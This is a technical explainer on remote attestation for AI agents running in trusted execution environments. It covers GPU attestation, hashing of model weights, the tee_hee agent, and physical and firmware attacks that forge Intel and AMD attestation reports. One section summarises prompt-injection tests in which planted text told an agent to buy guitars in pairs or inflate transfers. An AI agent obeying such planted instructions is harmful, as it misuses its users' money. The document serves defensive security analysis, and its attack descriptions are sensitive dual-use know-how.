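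5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed list of expected values for that driver and firmware, and compares.
6. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work. NVIDIA notes that this does not happen automatically after attestation.

The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine also agree on a shared secret and derive keys from it to protect the data sent between them. Otherwise, the operator could read or alter the data. Models too large for one GPU need the same protection between GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), confidential mode on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips also encrypts those links.

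A client who checks the GPU's report learns only that a genuine NVIDIA chip is in confidential mode with approved firmware. The report contains no hash of the model's weights or of the program that sends the GPU its work, so the operator could be running any model. Software on the CPU side has to identify the model and that program. Omega connects the two sides by putting the hash of the GPU's report inside the report that the CPU signs.

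The processor also anchors the pair because the GPU's protection depends on it. *C8s* (2026), a design for managing confidential workloads, notes that a GPU in confidential mode needs a processor with its own TEE. Gu and colleagues explain that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU, and has full authority to configure the GPU. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine therefore defeats the GPU's protection too. Intel recommends checking both reports together for the same reason. An attacker who forges the processor's report can put the hash of any GPU report in it, even one from another machine, as the next section describes.

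Gu and colleagues also found weak points in the connection to the GPU. The driver encrypts the content of its commands but leaves much of the accompanying data readable, including the pointers that mark which command comes next. An attacker who changed these pointers could reorder, repeat or skip commands, which they say may partially undermine the integrity of what the GPU executes. They reported this to NVIDIA. They could not assess the path that carries the calculations because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source.

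### Measuring the weights

A model's weights can fill many gigabytes, so hashing them takes noticeable time. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that hashes them on Intel TDX with an H100. An attested program loads the model into the TEE's protected memory and hashes the whole file there, because the operator could swap a file on disk after it was hashed but before it was loaded. The report on an answer contains hashes of the question, the model, the answer and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), along with the GPU's own attestation and a challenge.

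Hashing the 15-gigabyte Llama 3.1 8B took about 27 seconds. This nearly tripled the running time for a single question, from 14.5 seconds to 43.3. A session of 50 questions needs only one measurement of the model, so its time rose by just 13%, from 227 seconds to 256. (Chantasantitam and colleagues report overheads of 66% and 11% because they divide by the total time including the measurement.) At that speed, a 140-gigabyte model would take over four minutes to hash. That would be a long wait for a single question, but it would hardly matter for a trading agent that runs for weeks on the same loaded model.

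If the trading operator has privately fine-tuned an open model, the client has no published hash to compare against and cannot tell whether the fine-tuning taught the model to favour certain shares. The system can also attest how a model was made, for example that a particular training program turned model A into model B using dataset D. The client can combine this with a report showing that model B wrote the answer. Someone still has to inspect the dataset, but the operator cannot present a harmless one that it never used.

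Datasets bring a further difficulty, because they may be too large for protected memory and training programs usually read them from disk in random order. An ordinary hash would come out differently for each order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together:

H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, h converts a record and its position into a number, and q is a prime 2,048 bits long. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so H doesn't depend on the order in which records are read. Including the position catches an operator that returns record 7 when the program asked for record 3. This calculation takes roughly 2.4 milliseconds per record, which came to 5.6% of the total time for training GPT-2, a small older model, but about 40% for tasks such as preparing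 a dataset, which involve little other computation per record.

### Keys for the right program only

A client can use an attestation report to decide whether to release a secret, as well as whether to believe an answer. Suppose the trading client keeps the password to the exchange account and sends it only to a TEE whose report shows the approved measurement. If the operator deletes the $10,000 cap, the measurement changes, the client withholds the password, and the altered program cannot trade. This protects the client better than discovering the missing cap afterwards.

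The secret can also be the key to an encrypted model. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a procedure in which software inside the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to a remote verifier. The verifier releases the key only if the evidence passes. In principle, this could let the owner of a closed model run it on someone else's machine without giving that person the weights.

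Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across many machines. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line with full rights inside a confidential virtual machine. The administrator could then probably read any key delivered to the machine as a whole.

Their system, EnclaveX, therefore releases keys to a single application. A key service, which runs in its own TEE, first checks the virtual machine and the GPU. A module in the virtual machine's kernel then hashes the running application and signs the hash. The service sends the keys only if this hash is also on the approved list. EnclaveX also blocks memory dumps, so the administrator cannot copy the keys out of the application's memory. The extra steps did not measurably slow the model compared with running it in a confidential virtual machine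 alone.

After the release, the secret is only as safe as the program that holds it. Anyone who can edit the list of approved measurements can approve a program that leaks the secret, so the trading client should not let the operator control that list.

### An agent with its own password

As an experiment, people from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, applied these ideas to a social-media account. They built tee_hee, an agent that posted on X (formerly Twitter) every 30 minutes. It launched on 29 October 2024, according to Phala, which publishes the software framework the agent ran on. Developers of earlier agents on X knew the account passwords and could write posts themselves. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* explains how tee_hee was supposed to prevent this.

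The program ran in a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX. Its developers gave it the login details of an email account and an X account. The program checked that the email account had no recovery options and replaced its password with one generated inside the TEE. It then did the same on X, linked the X account to that mailbox, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. It also generated an Ethereum wallet's private key, which never left the TEE.

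The program requested its attestation report immediately after changing the password on X. The report contained the account's name and the measurement of the virtual machine's image. Anyone could use the report and the public source code to check that a program that does not reveal the password had taken over the account. This is good evidence about the agent's code and its link to the account.

The language model ran elsewhere and was accessed through OpenRouter, which Jin and colleagues also used for their guardrail. Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted OpenRouter to run the model faithfully, and no attestation report covered the model's weights.

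X and the email provider, Cock.li, also kept their usual control over the agent's accounts, because their login systems ran outside the TEE. X could have reset the password, suspended the account or posted in the agent's name. Cock.li could have opened the mailbox and used it to request a new password from X. Nous Research suggests that platforms could run part of their login systems in attested enclaves. It also suggests that the agent could sign each post with its Ethereum key and readers could ignore unsigned posts, which would need no cooperation from X. Readers could then recognise a forged post, although X could still delete genuine ones.

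The exclusive control was temporary by design. Seven days after launch, the program printed the passwords to a log so that its developers could recover the account. They could also unplug the machine at any time.

The report is evidence that no developer could log in during those seven days. It does not support Nous Research's description of the result as "truly autonomous", because people wrote the program and a model on somebody else's computer generated the words.

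### What a complete report leaves out

No agreed standard yet defines what an agent's attestation should contain. Messous, Morand and Liu (2026) proposed one in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft defines 13 claims that a signed report could carry, including a hash of the model, an identifier for its training data, a hash of its input policy, and the addresses the agent may contact. Some claims are much easier to verify than others. A TEE can hash a model file, but an identifier for the training data is just text that somebody typed in, unless a system like that of Chantasantitam and colleagues attested the training.

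The draft is an individual submission with no official standing, and no IETF working group has adopted it. It expired on 27 August 2026, and no newer version seems to have followed. An earlier IETF draft on attesting what agents can do, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, has also expired.

None of the 13 claims covers whether the agent's tools returned true information, and Omega does not establish this either. It logs every tool call and gives the client the relevant part of the log, and Bodea and colleagues list attestation of tools among its defences. But attesting a tool only identifies the program that answered. The operator's price feed could run the published code and still take false prices from a database that the operator edits. To catch this, the client or the agent has to compare the price with an independent source.

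Text that the agent reads can also contain instructions, and a language model may follow them as if they came from its user. Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack like this on an agent that used OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B. In one, the planted text said that guitars must always be bought in pairs. In another, the user asked the agent to send $125, and the planted text instructed it to add 1,000 to the amount of any transfer. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without policies and in none with Omega's policies, which included a limit of one purchase and a requirement that the user confirm each transfer.

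Bodea and colleagues wrote each policy with the attack in mind, so this result mainly shows that Omega enforces the policies it is given. Users would have to anticipate attacks themselves and read what they confirm. The planted text also still affected the agent when a policy was in place. The agent made the correct tool call for 99% of requests under normal conditions, 71% with planted text, and 81% with planted text and a policy. With a smaller DeepSeek model, planted text cut the rate from 76% to 18%, and the policy raised it only to 27%.

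For the trading agent, the planted text might be in a news article and recommend a particular share. A $9,000 order for that share on the permitted exchange is under the $10,000 cap, so a policy with only those two rules would allow it. The client would receive a valid report with the correct hashes for the code, the weights, the client's request and the list of trades. The report does not cover the article, so the client would have to find it in the log, if the log kept its text.

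## TEE.fail: forged attestations from a probe on the memory bus

An attestation report can be trusted only if the key that signs it is secret. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that the owner of an Intel server can extract such a key with equipment costing less than $1,000. The owner can then sign a report containing any measurement, without running a TEE. If the trading operator did this, the client's software would accept a report with the correct hash of the published program while a different program traded the $100,000.

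### Equal data, equal ciphertext

A server keeps most of its working data in memory modules outside the processor. An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a module and its slot and lets whoever installs it watch the traffic. The processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it out, so the observer sees only ciphertext.

However, server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt this data deterministically. The same data at the same memory address gives the same ciphertext as long as the encryption key doesn't change (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). An observer who cannot decrypt anything can still tell when a value recurs at that address.

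A toy example shows how much this can reveal. Suppose a program works through a secret number one base-4 digit at a time and writes each digit to the same address. Its public code shows that it first writes 0, 1, 2 and 3 to that address as a self-test.

| What the program writes | What the observer sees |
|---|---|
| Self-test: 0, 1, 2, 3 | 7C, 19, E2, 40 |
| Four secret digits | E2, 7C, 40, 7C |

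The observer looks up the second row in the first and gets 2, 0, 3, 0, the base-4 digits of 140, without learning the encryption key. If the encryption changed with every write, the second row would contain four unfamiliar values and the self-test would not help decode them.

Real signing software can leak in a similar way. To sign with ECDSA, a common signature scheme that Intel uses here, a program picks a fresh secret number *k* and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, the program first computes a table of multiples of that point, then goes through *k* a few bits at a time and fetches the table entry for those bits. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the table entries' ciphertexts and matched each fetched entry to it, recovering *k* piece by piece.

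Anyone who knows *k* for a single signature can calculate the private key *d*:

d = (s × k − z) / r mod n

Here *r* and *s* are the two numbers that make up the signature, *z* is the hash of the signed message, and *n* is a public constant. None of these is secret, so the scheme is secure only if *k* stays secret.

Intel's earlier version of SGX, for desktop and laptop processors, did not have this weakness because it varied the encryption on every write, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up the variation to protect up to 1 TB on servers, as large virtual machines require. Chuang and colleagues think that protecting that much memory while varying the encryption will take further research.

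### From one stolen key to any report

On an Intel machine, a report normally gets its authority through a chain of keys.

1. Intel issues a certificate for a key that belongs to one particular processor, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK).
2. A small enclave that Intel has signed, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, uses the PCK to vouch for a second key, the attestation key.
3. Another Intel enclave, the Quoting Enclave, uses the attestation key to sign reports on the software running on that processor.
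4. The client's software follows the signatures back to Intel's root certificate. It also looks up whether the processor has the current security fixes. If it does, its status is UpToDate, the highest level of trust.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the PCK, which let them create their own attestation key and sign it without any Quoting Enclave. An attestation key signed with a stolen PCK has a valid chain of signatures up to Intel's root, even if the operator generated the key on a laptop.

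SGX and TDX both rely on the Provisioning Certification Enclave, so a leak from this one SGX enclave also undermines every report on a TDX virtual machine. (Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. TDX will then presumably need another place to keep this key, but moving it would not by itself change how the memory encryption works.)

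The attacked machine had UpToDate status, so the client cannot protect itself by requiring the latest fixes. An attacker can also use one stolen key to sign forged reports for any number of other computers, although all of them would appear to be the same processor.

### Time, money and skill

Earlier estimates put the cost of equipment for watching a memory bus at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Their recording device was an outdated model not designed for this kind of memory. It could watch only one of the server's many memory channels, but a server's owner can use the operating system to direct data to that channel.

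The attack needs to observe only one signing operation. *TEE.fail*'s own summary concentrates on cost. The usual figure for how long the attack takes, about 15 minutes, comes from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain on TEEs. Whether the attack takes 15 minutes or an hour matters little if the attacker owns the machine, but it matters more for a technician who has to finish before somebody walks in.

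### What the forged reports got past

Chuang and colleagues tried their forged reports on systems that people use, including BuilderNet, though according to the Ritual survey the BuilderNet instance they tested was not in production. BuilderNet assembles new blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX to protect that process, and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. The operator of a trading agent could do the same to a client, who would hold a forged report that appeared to rule this out.

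TEE.fail also targeted dstack, Phala's kit for running ordinary packaged software inside TDX. The forged reports defeated TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on dstack. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on two such applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both ran without TEE protection and still passed attestation, including NVIDIA's attestation for the GPU.

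TEE.fail took a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer and presented it as its own, so it didn't have to break the GPU. Only the processor's report ties a GPU to a particular machine, so an operator that can forge the processor's report can claim any GPU whose report it can get. It can also claim to run any model by putting that model's hash in the forged report while a cheaper model generates the answers.

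The finding most relevant to AI agents concerns ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building them. Chuang and colleagues sent a forged report to a test network of Automata, whose software checks Intel reports on blockchains, and the report passed. The Ritual survey notes that their paper names ElizaOS among the projects that lose their guarantees because they rely on Automata. The researchers did not attack ElizaOS itself. Some of Automata's users add their own checks, such as lists of permitted operators, so the damage to a particular agent depends on whether a valid report was enough for it to be trusted.

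Protecting Intel's signing enclaves better would not solve the problem, because an attacker can target an application's enclave directly. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million that runs private contracts. All the machines that run Secret share one master key. They extracted one machine's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key.

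The attack on AMD's SEV-SNP worked in this direct way too. AMD's latest server processors, the Zen 5 generation, have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory but does not stop someone who is watching the bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine. The code was written to take the same time whatever the secret is, but that does not prevent leaks through repeated values.

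Sakurai lists SGX and TDX, but not SEV-SNP, as TEEs that keep the attestation key in main memory, where this attack can reach it. An AMD report may therefore remain genuine. But a trading client could still be deceived if the program signs its lists of trades with a key generated inside the TEE, because an operator that extracts this key can sign any list. The report would still correctly identify the code that started, but it would no longer show that this code produced the lists.

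### Related attacks on the memory bus

*TEE.fail* had two close predecessors, both made public on 30 September 2025 and both targeting older DDR4 memory. WireTap, by largely the same American researchers, also watched the bus for repeated ciphertexts and, according to SecurityWeek, extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes. The researchers used forged reports to join Secret's test network as a trusted machine. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with the signals on the bus. It makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so that an attacker can reach protected data through an address that looks harmless. KU Leuven says the device costs under 50 euros and works on both Intel and AMD servers. Intel (2025) recommends an integrity mode in its newer processors as additional protection against this kind of address manipulation, but not as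 a remedy for WireTap.

A year later, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) extended cheap, active attacks to current servers. The team built an interposer for DDR5 memory that drops chosen writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. They used this to switch a TDX virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestation reports. The device is compact, works at full speed and takes minutes to install, whereas the equipment for *TEE.fail* was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which somebody might notice.

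DDRop also shows that replacing deterministic encryption would not be enough. It compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. The lock keeps the contents private, but the owner cannot tell if the latest entry is missing. A complete fix would need both non-deterministic encryption and a way to prove that the data in memory is current.

### The manufacturers' position

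Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the vulnerability. Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), confirms that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and to Xeon 6, but Intel still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same view and announces no mitigations. Intel has also told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption through an update, so affected processors will remain vulnerable.

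Intel and AMD had documented this limit before TEE.fail. Intel described it in a 2021 paper on SGX for servers, and AMD listed physical attacks as out of scope in its technical paper on SEV-SNP. Both companies designed their server TEEs for data centres, where the operator provides the physical security.

Chuang and colleagues reply that many projects use TEEs for the opposite purpose, to avoid trusting the operator. These projects let anyone join from anywhere if their machine provides a valid attestation report. Such an operator has the server in its own building and often has a financial reason to attack it.

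The researchers and the manufacturers hardly disagree on the facts, and they give much the same advice: "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud". For the client of an AI agent, *TEE.fail* undermines an advantage that SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP had over Nitro, which was that the chip maker backs the evidence even when the operator owns the machine. A TDX report from a machine the operator controls is now worth little more than the operator's word. The same goes for tee_hee, the agent that had sole control of its account on X, since its developers could reach the machine. There is no sign that they cheated, but their attestation report can't rule it out.

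### Asking who has the machine

If the hardware cannot withstand physical attacks by its owner, the client needs to know who the owner is. An ordinary attestation report does not identify the owner, and a server in a guarded data centre produces the same report as one in a garage.

A custody endorsement is a separate signed statement of who physically controls a given processor. Schemes differ in who signs it, but most use an identifier that the manufacturer assigns to each processor. Sakurai's version has four steps.

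1. The organisation that owns the server checks the manufacturer's signature on the server's certificate or report, and reads the identifier from it.
2. It signs a statement that this processor is under its management, and publishes it.
3. The client's software carries out ordinary remote attestation.
4. The software compares the identifier in the verified evidence with the one in the endorsement, and rejects the machine if they differ.

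Suppose the trading operator extracts the PCK from its own server, then downloads Microsoft's endorsement of a server in a Microsoft data centre. The forged report carries Intel's certificate for the stolen key, which contains the identifier of the operator's server. The operator cannot change that identifier without Intel's signature, so it does not match the one in Microsoft's endorsement and step 4 fails. The operator can still forge reports for its own server as before, but cannot pass that server off as one of Microsoft's.

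Sakurai measured the extra check at about 5 milliseconds, so speed is no obstacle. The difficulty is keeping endorsements accurate. A company has to withdraw them when it sells or scraps a server. Also, if an attacker steals a key from a server in the warehouse, before the company receives it, that key will carry an identifier that the company later endorses. Sakurai suggests using a function Intel provides to reset the machine's identity when it goes into service.

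### Amazon, Microsoft and Google compared

The big cloud companies already differ in how much a client can learn about custody. The Ritual survey compares them in detail as of the first half of 2026. Its author has an interest in TEEs being repairable, and Ritual runs on Phala's dstack. Still, the author begins by admitting that a decentralised network of TEEs is not yet fit to guard a billion dollars.

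| Service | What the evidence identifies | Signed link to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The customer's image | Yes, Amazon signs each report |
| Azure confidential virtual machines | Microsoft's own software layer, then the customer's system through a virtual security chip | Yes, through that chip's certificate |
| Google Cloud confidential virtual machines | Google's firmware and the virtual machine, in Intel's or AMD's standard format | None |
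| Google Confidential Space | The customer's container (a packaged program) | Yes, Google signs a token |
| Rented physical servers, such as OVH's | The customer's system, in the standard format | None |

A Nitro report signed with Amazon's root key can only come from Amazon, so a verifier knows that Amazon has custody of the server. According to the survey, Nitro has no memory encryption and does not protect against an Amazon employee with physical access. Proof-of-Guardrail runs on Nitro, so the developer who rents the enclave cannot put a probe on the server's memory.

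Azure's evidence also leads to a signature by the provider, but the hardware's report measures a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published source code for this layer, but nobody outside the company can rebuild it and match it to the measurement. A client of an agent on Azure therefore gets good evidence about where the machine is but weaker evidence about what is running on it.

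Google's confidential virtual machines, by contrast, give the client Intel's report without a proprietary layer on top, which makes the report easier to check independently. But Google doesn't sign anything that ties the processor to one of its data centres. The survey describes booting Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement, which would produce a report just like one from Google's data centre. An operator could advertise an agent as running on Google Cloud, run it at home, and forge its attestations.

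When the survey was done, Google was reportedly working on linking its reports to its own machines, possibly for release by mid-2026. A client should check the evidence for that signature, because an agent described as running in a "confidential VM on Google Cloud" may not have it.

AMD processors have a further option, which the survey overlooks when it states that nobody has announced an equivalent of Intel's scheme. Sakurai describes a type of signing key that AMD issues to cloud companies registered with it. If a cloud company installs this key on a server, the server's reports carry a certificate tied to that company. Only cloud companies appear to be eligible, so a bank or a small hosting firm could not use such a key for its own machines.

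### Intel's endorsements and Proof of Cloud

Intel's answer is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), which the server's owner or a fleet manager signs instead of Intel. Any owner of an Intel server can sign one, including a small hosting company. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, draft of July 2026) defines the format. Each endorsement links one processor's identifier to one owner's name, preferably an internet domain name, and has start and end dates.

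With this format, the client needs its own list of signers whose buildings and staff it trusts, because a dishonest operator can register a company, buy a server and sign a valid endorsement of it. The operator could even name Amazon as the owner, since the draft allows the signer and the owner to be different parties. Bronk and colleagues therefore recommend that verification software show both names.

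Endorsements can also remain valid after the hosting company has sold the server. Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default, and the draft has no built-in way to revoke one early. If a hosting company sold a server after two years, the endorsement would stay valid for three more, and the buyer could attack the server and present the endorsement with the forged reports. Bronk and colleagues advise shorter lifetimes, renewed along with the processor's other certificates. A client can refuse endorsements older than a few months, but only if the hosting company issues new ones that often.

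By late 2026, Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) scheme had advanced since the survey, whose author complained that the tools had not yet appeared. Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel has since announced the first release of a tool that extracts the identifiers, in a post titled *Platform Ownership Endorsements*. In September 2026, Sakurai described POE as part of Intel's standard attestation software. The format is still a draft and covers only SGX and TDX. An agent's client next needs hosting companies to issue endorsements, which they can choose whether to do.

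Sakurai's own *TEE Anchor* extends the idea to AMD and Arm processors, using the kind of certificates websites use. It is a prototype from Sakurai's employer, Acompany, so the same paper's criticisms of POE and Proof of Cloud come from a competitor. Still, Intel's draft confirms the complaint that POE's coverage is narrow.

Proof of Cloud is for cases where the data centre's owner will not sign anything. An alliance of organisations, several of which run networks that the attacks affected, verifies which processors are in which facilities and records this in a shared register. The plan has three levels, and at the first, people witness that a particular provider controls a particular processor. The second would add cryptographic evidence from a separate security chip, and the third would add continuous monitoring.

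Only the first level was in operation at the time of the survey, and outsiders could not yet search the register. Sakurai's September 2026 account describes a signed register to which members add machines by majority vote, and lists tamper-evident radio tags as one method of verification. Sending witnesses to inspect individual processors is slow and expensive, so the approach may suit a network of a few dozen servers better than a cloud with hundreds of thousands. A witness can also only vouch for the day of the visit, so until monitoring exists, the client has to assume that nobody has moved or opened the server since.

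### Does this only restore trust in a few cloud companies?

One reader of the survey asked whether it concluded that TEEs don't work and people should trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Its author replied that the attacks succeed when the attacker has physical control of the machine, and that a cloud company's endorsement shows the attacker doesn't have it. The author accepted the drawback of concentrating trust in a few companies, which POE and Proof of Cloud might reduce by letting others vouch for machines.

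The reply is convincing for someone in the trading client's position. On an ordinary server rented from Amazon, the operator can swap the program or the model at any time, and Amazon has no reason to tell the client. With attestation and a custody endorsement, the operator would need an accomplice inside the cloud company. The client still has to trust a company, but trusting the cloud company is a real improvement over trusting an unknown operator, because the cloud company would risk an enormous business by helping somebody overcharge by $2,000 on a share purchase.

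It is much less satisfying for projects that set out to need no trusted company. WireTap recommended that networks stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted members. The survey found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to afterwards.

The cloud company's staff remain a risk. KU Leuven mentions maintenance workers and state surveillance as possible routes to a server's motherboard, and DDRop could be installed in a few minutes during a normal repair. The survey considers this unlikely at the largest companies. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and a probe attack involves several people, any of whom might reveal it.

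The author worries more about methods that are harder to detect. Google publishes its firmware as a compiled file without the source code, so outsiders cannot easily tell what it does. When a virtual machine starts, the host also gives it configuration tables that can contain executable code, and Google does not publish signed reference values for them. Someone at Google, or someone with legal power over Google, could use the firmware or these tables to tamper with a virtual machine without going near a memory module. The author cites the more than 11,000 national security letters that the US government issued in 2023, which forbid the recipient from telling the customer. The survey describes these letters as demands for records, so the government would probably not use them to order altered firmware. But it may still try to compel a company that is able to tamper with its customers' virtual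 machines.

Spreading an agent over several providers in different countries makes false results easier to detect but secrets easier to steal. If three providers run the same program on the same inputs, one honest provider is enough to expose a false result, provided that honest runs agree. But if all three hold a copy of the exchange password, an attacker can steal it by breaking into the least secure one.

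POE would make such spreading easier, since a client could choose among many hosting companies instead of three. But an endorsement contains a name and no information about guards or locks. A client can reasonably guess how secure a Microsoft data centre is, but for a hosting company with one building and forty employees, somebody would have to inspect the site, as the witnesses for Proof of Cloud do.

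Researchers are also working on chips that could work without endorsements. One design regenerates its key from tiny physical irregularities in the silicon instead of storing it, and probing tends to destroy those irregularities. The programme for that component alone is planned to take four years.

Custody endorsements protect against people with physical access to the machine, but they weren't designed to stop software-only attacks like the one that *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) uses to extract a root secret from AMD's Milan processors.

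## Failures without physical access: AMD's root secret and redirected connections

TEE.fail needed a probe on the server's memory, and a well-guarded data centre can keep probes out. In 2026, researchers published two kinds of attack that need no physical access. The first lets an administrator of certain AMD servers forge those servers' attestation reports. In the second, the report is genuine, but the client sends its data to a different machine from the one it checked.

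### Why old firmware cannot sign as new firmware

In AMD's server chips, the secure processor that manages the encryption keys also signs attestation reports. It runs its own firmware, in which researchers have repeatedly found flaws. AMD fixes these with updates, but the machine's owner can undo a fix by reinstalling an old, flawed version (a firmware rollback).

In AMD's TEEs before SEV-SNP, each chip signed its reports with one key that never changed. An attacker could roll the firmware back, use a known flaw to read the key, and then sign reports that falsely listed the latest firmware version. Firmware updates could not fix this because the stolen key stayed valid.

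With SEV-SNP, AMD gave every firmware version its own signing key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, by Muyan Shen and Yu Qin, describes how the chip derives this key. Each chip has a root secret, R, stored in fuses (tiny switches that can be set only once). When the machine starts, code permanently built into the chip hashes R a number of times, passes the result to the firmware, and blocks any further reading of R. The higher the firmware's version number, the fewer times the code hashes R. In a simplified chain with four versions, the secrets would be as follows, where H is the hash function.

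| Firmware version | Secret it receives |
|---|---|
| 4 | H(R) |
| 3 | H(H(R)) |
| 2 | H(H(H(R))) |
| 1 | H(H(H(H(R)))) |

An attacker who breaks into version 2 can hash its secret once more to get version 1's. AMD allows this on purpose, so an updated machine can still attest as an older one. To get version 3's secret, the attacker would have to run the hash function backwards, which nobody knows how to do. A client who insists on version 4 is therefore safe from this attacker.

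In the real chain, version numbers run from 0 to 255. The secret for version *v* comes from applying a hash 255 − *v* times to R, then a slightly different hash once. The bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode each have their own version number and chain, and each chain after the first starts from the previous one's result. The client's software reads the version numbers in the report and fetches AMD's certificate for that chip at those versions. If an older version's key signed the report, the signature doesn't match the certificate.

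All of this depends on R. Someone who has R can hash it once and sign as version 4 while the machine runs version 1, and AMD's server will supply a genuine certificate for the key. The attacker can also put any measurement in the report. According to Shen and Qin, the attacker can even sign as a version that AMD has not released yet.

### Getting the root secret out of Milan

Shen and Qin extracted R using only software from AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, code-named Milan, which were the first to support SEV-SNP. They tested the EPYC 7413. Their attack combines two flaws:

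- MilanLaunchy: AMD's signature covers some start-up firmware in its encrypted form and not the decrypted result, so an attacker who tampers with the decryption key can make the secure processor run unsigned code.
- BadFuse: the chip stops firmware from reading the fuses that hold R but not from writing to security fuses, and an attacker can use this write access to recover R.

AMD had disclosed the weakness behind MilanLaunchy in 2021, without technical details. In response, it stopped shipping encrypted firmware and raised the bootloader's version number. Shen and Qin consider this effective against MilanLaunchy on its own. An attacker can still reinstall the old firmware and take control of it, but gets only the secret for the lowest version, which a careful client rejects. The versioned keys worked as AMD intended until BadFuse gave access to the root secret.

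The attacker needs full control of the server's ordinary software and the ability to replace its start-up firmware, which administrators can do through a remote management interface. A customer who rents one virtual machine has neither, but the trading operator would have both on a server it owned, and some of a cloud company's administrators might too. Guards and locks don't prevent the attack, because an administrator can carry it out from another building. Shen and Qin mention an earlier attack that reached the same secret by disturbing the chip's power supply, but it usually required opening the server.

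The researchers reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. Partly because the flaw also affects some of its workstation processors, AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 12 May, when it published a security brief. They reported BadFuse on 8 April. AMD replied on 29 April that an internal expert did not believe any action was necessary, because the attacker first needs MilanLaunchy, which relies on a vulnerability already disclosed.

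AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that is impossible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. That is true of the firmware, but it doesn't help a client whose operator chooses the firmware, because the flawed start-up code is built into the chip and Milan doesn't prevent a return to an old bootloader. In its reply on BadFuse, AMD also seems to miss the purpose of its own versioned keys. They are meant to keep flaws in old firmware from compromising newer versions, but BadFuse uses such a flaw to forge reports for the newest version.

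In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) classify the extraction as a compromise of the trust anchor. SEV-SNP's threat model excludes such compromises, along with physical attacks. They describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with trust in one. A client who relies on an AMD report trusts AMD to have protected one 32-byte secret in each chip.

### What a client can still refuse

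The published attack does not work on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. Their secure processor also compares a hash of the decrypted firmware with a signed value, which blocks MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan, so later chips may have the same weakness in their fuses. An attacker would need another way to run code on the secure processor to find out.

The safest response for a client is to refuse Milan processors. A client can recognize them even when the report is forged, because the report needs AMD's certificate for the chip's key, and that certificate identifies the processor family. Requiring the latest firmware is not enough, because the forger can produce a valid signature for the latest version. Shen and Qin have published working code, so a dishonest operator wouldn't have to rediscover the attack.

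Checking versions properly is still worthwhile on other generations, but clients can get it wrong. The security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp users' messages inside TEEs. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker with compromised old firmware could have lied about its patch level. Meta fixed this by checking the claimed level against AMD's signed certificate and rejecting anything below a minimum written into the app's source code. An attacker with a Milan chip's leaked root secret would still pass this check.

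A custody endorsement for a Milan server rules out an operator attacking its own machine, but the cloud company's administrators could still attack it. The endorsement may also be weaker if it relies on the signing key that AMD issues to cloud companies. Shen and Qin explain that this key reaches the processor through a channel protected by the VCEK and inherits the same guarantees, so someone who extracted the root secret R could presumably get the key too. Second-hand servers are riskier because a previous owner may have extracted R, and the new owner cannot replace it.

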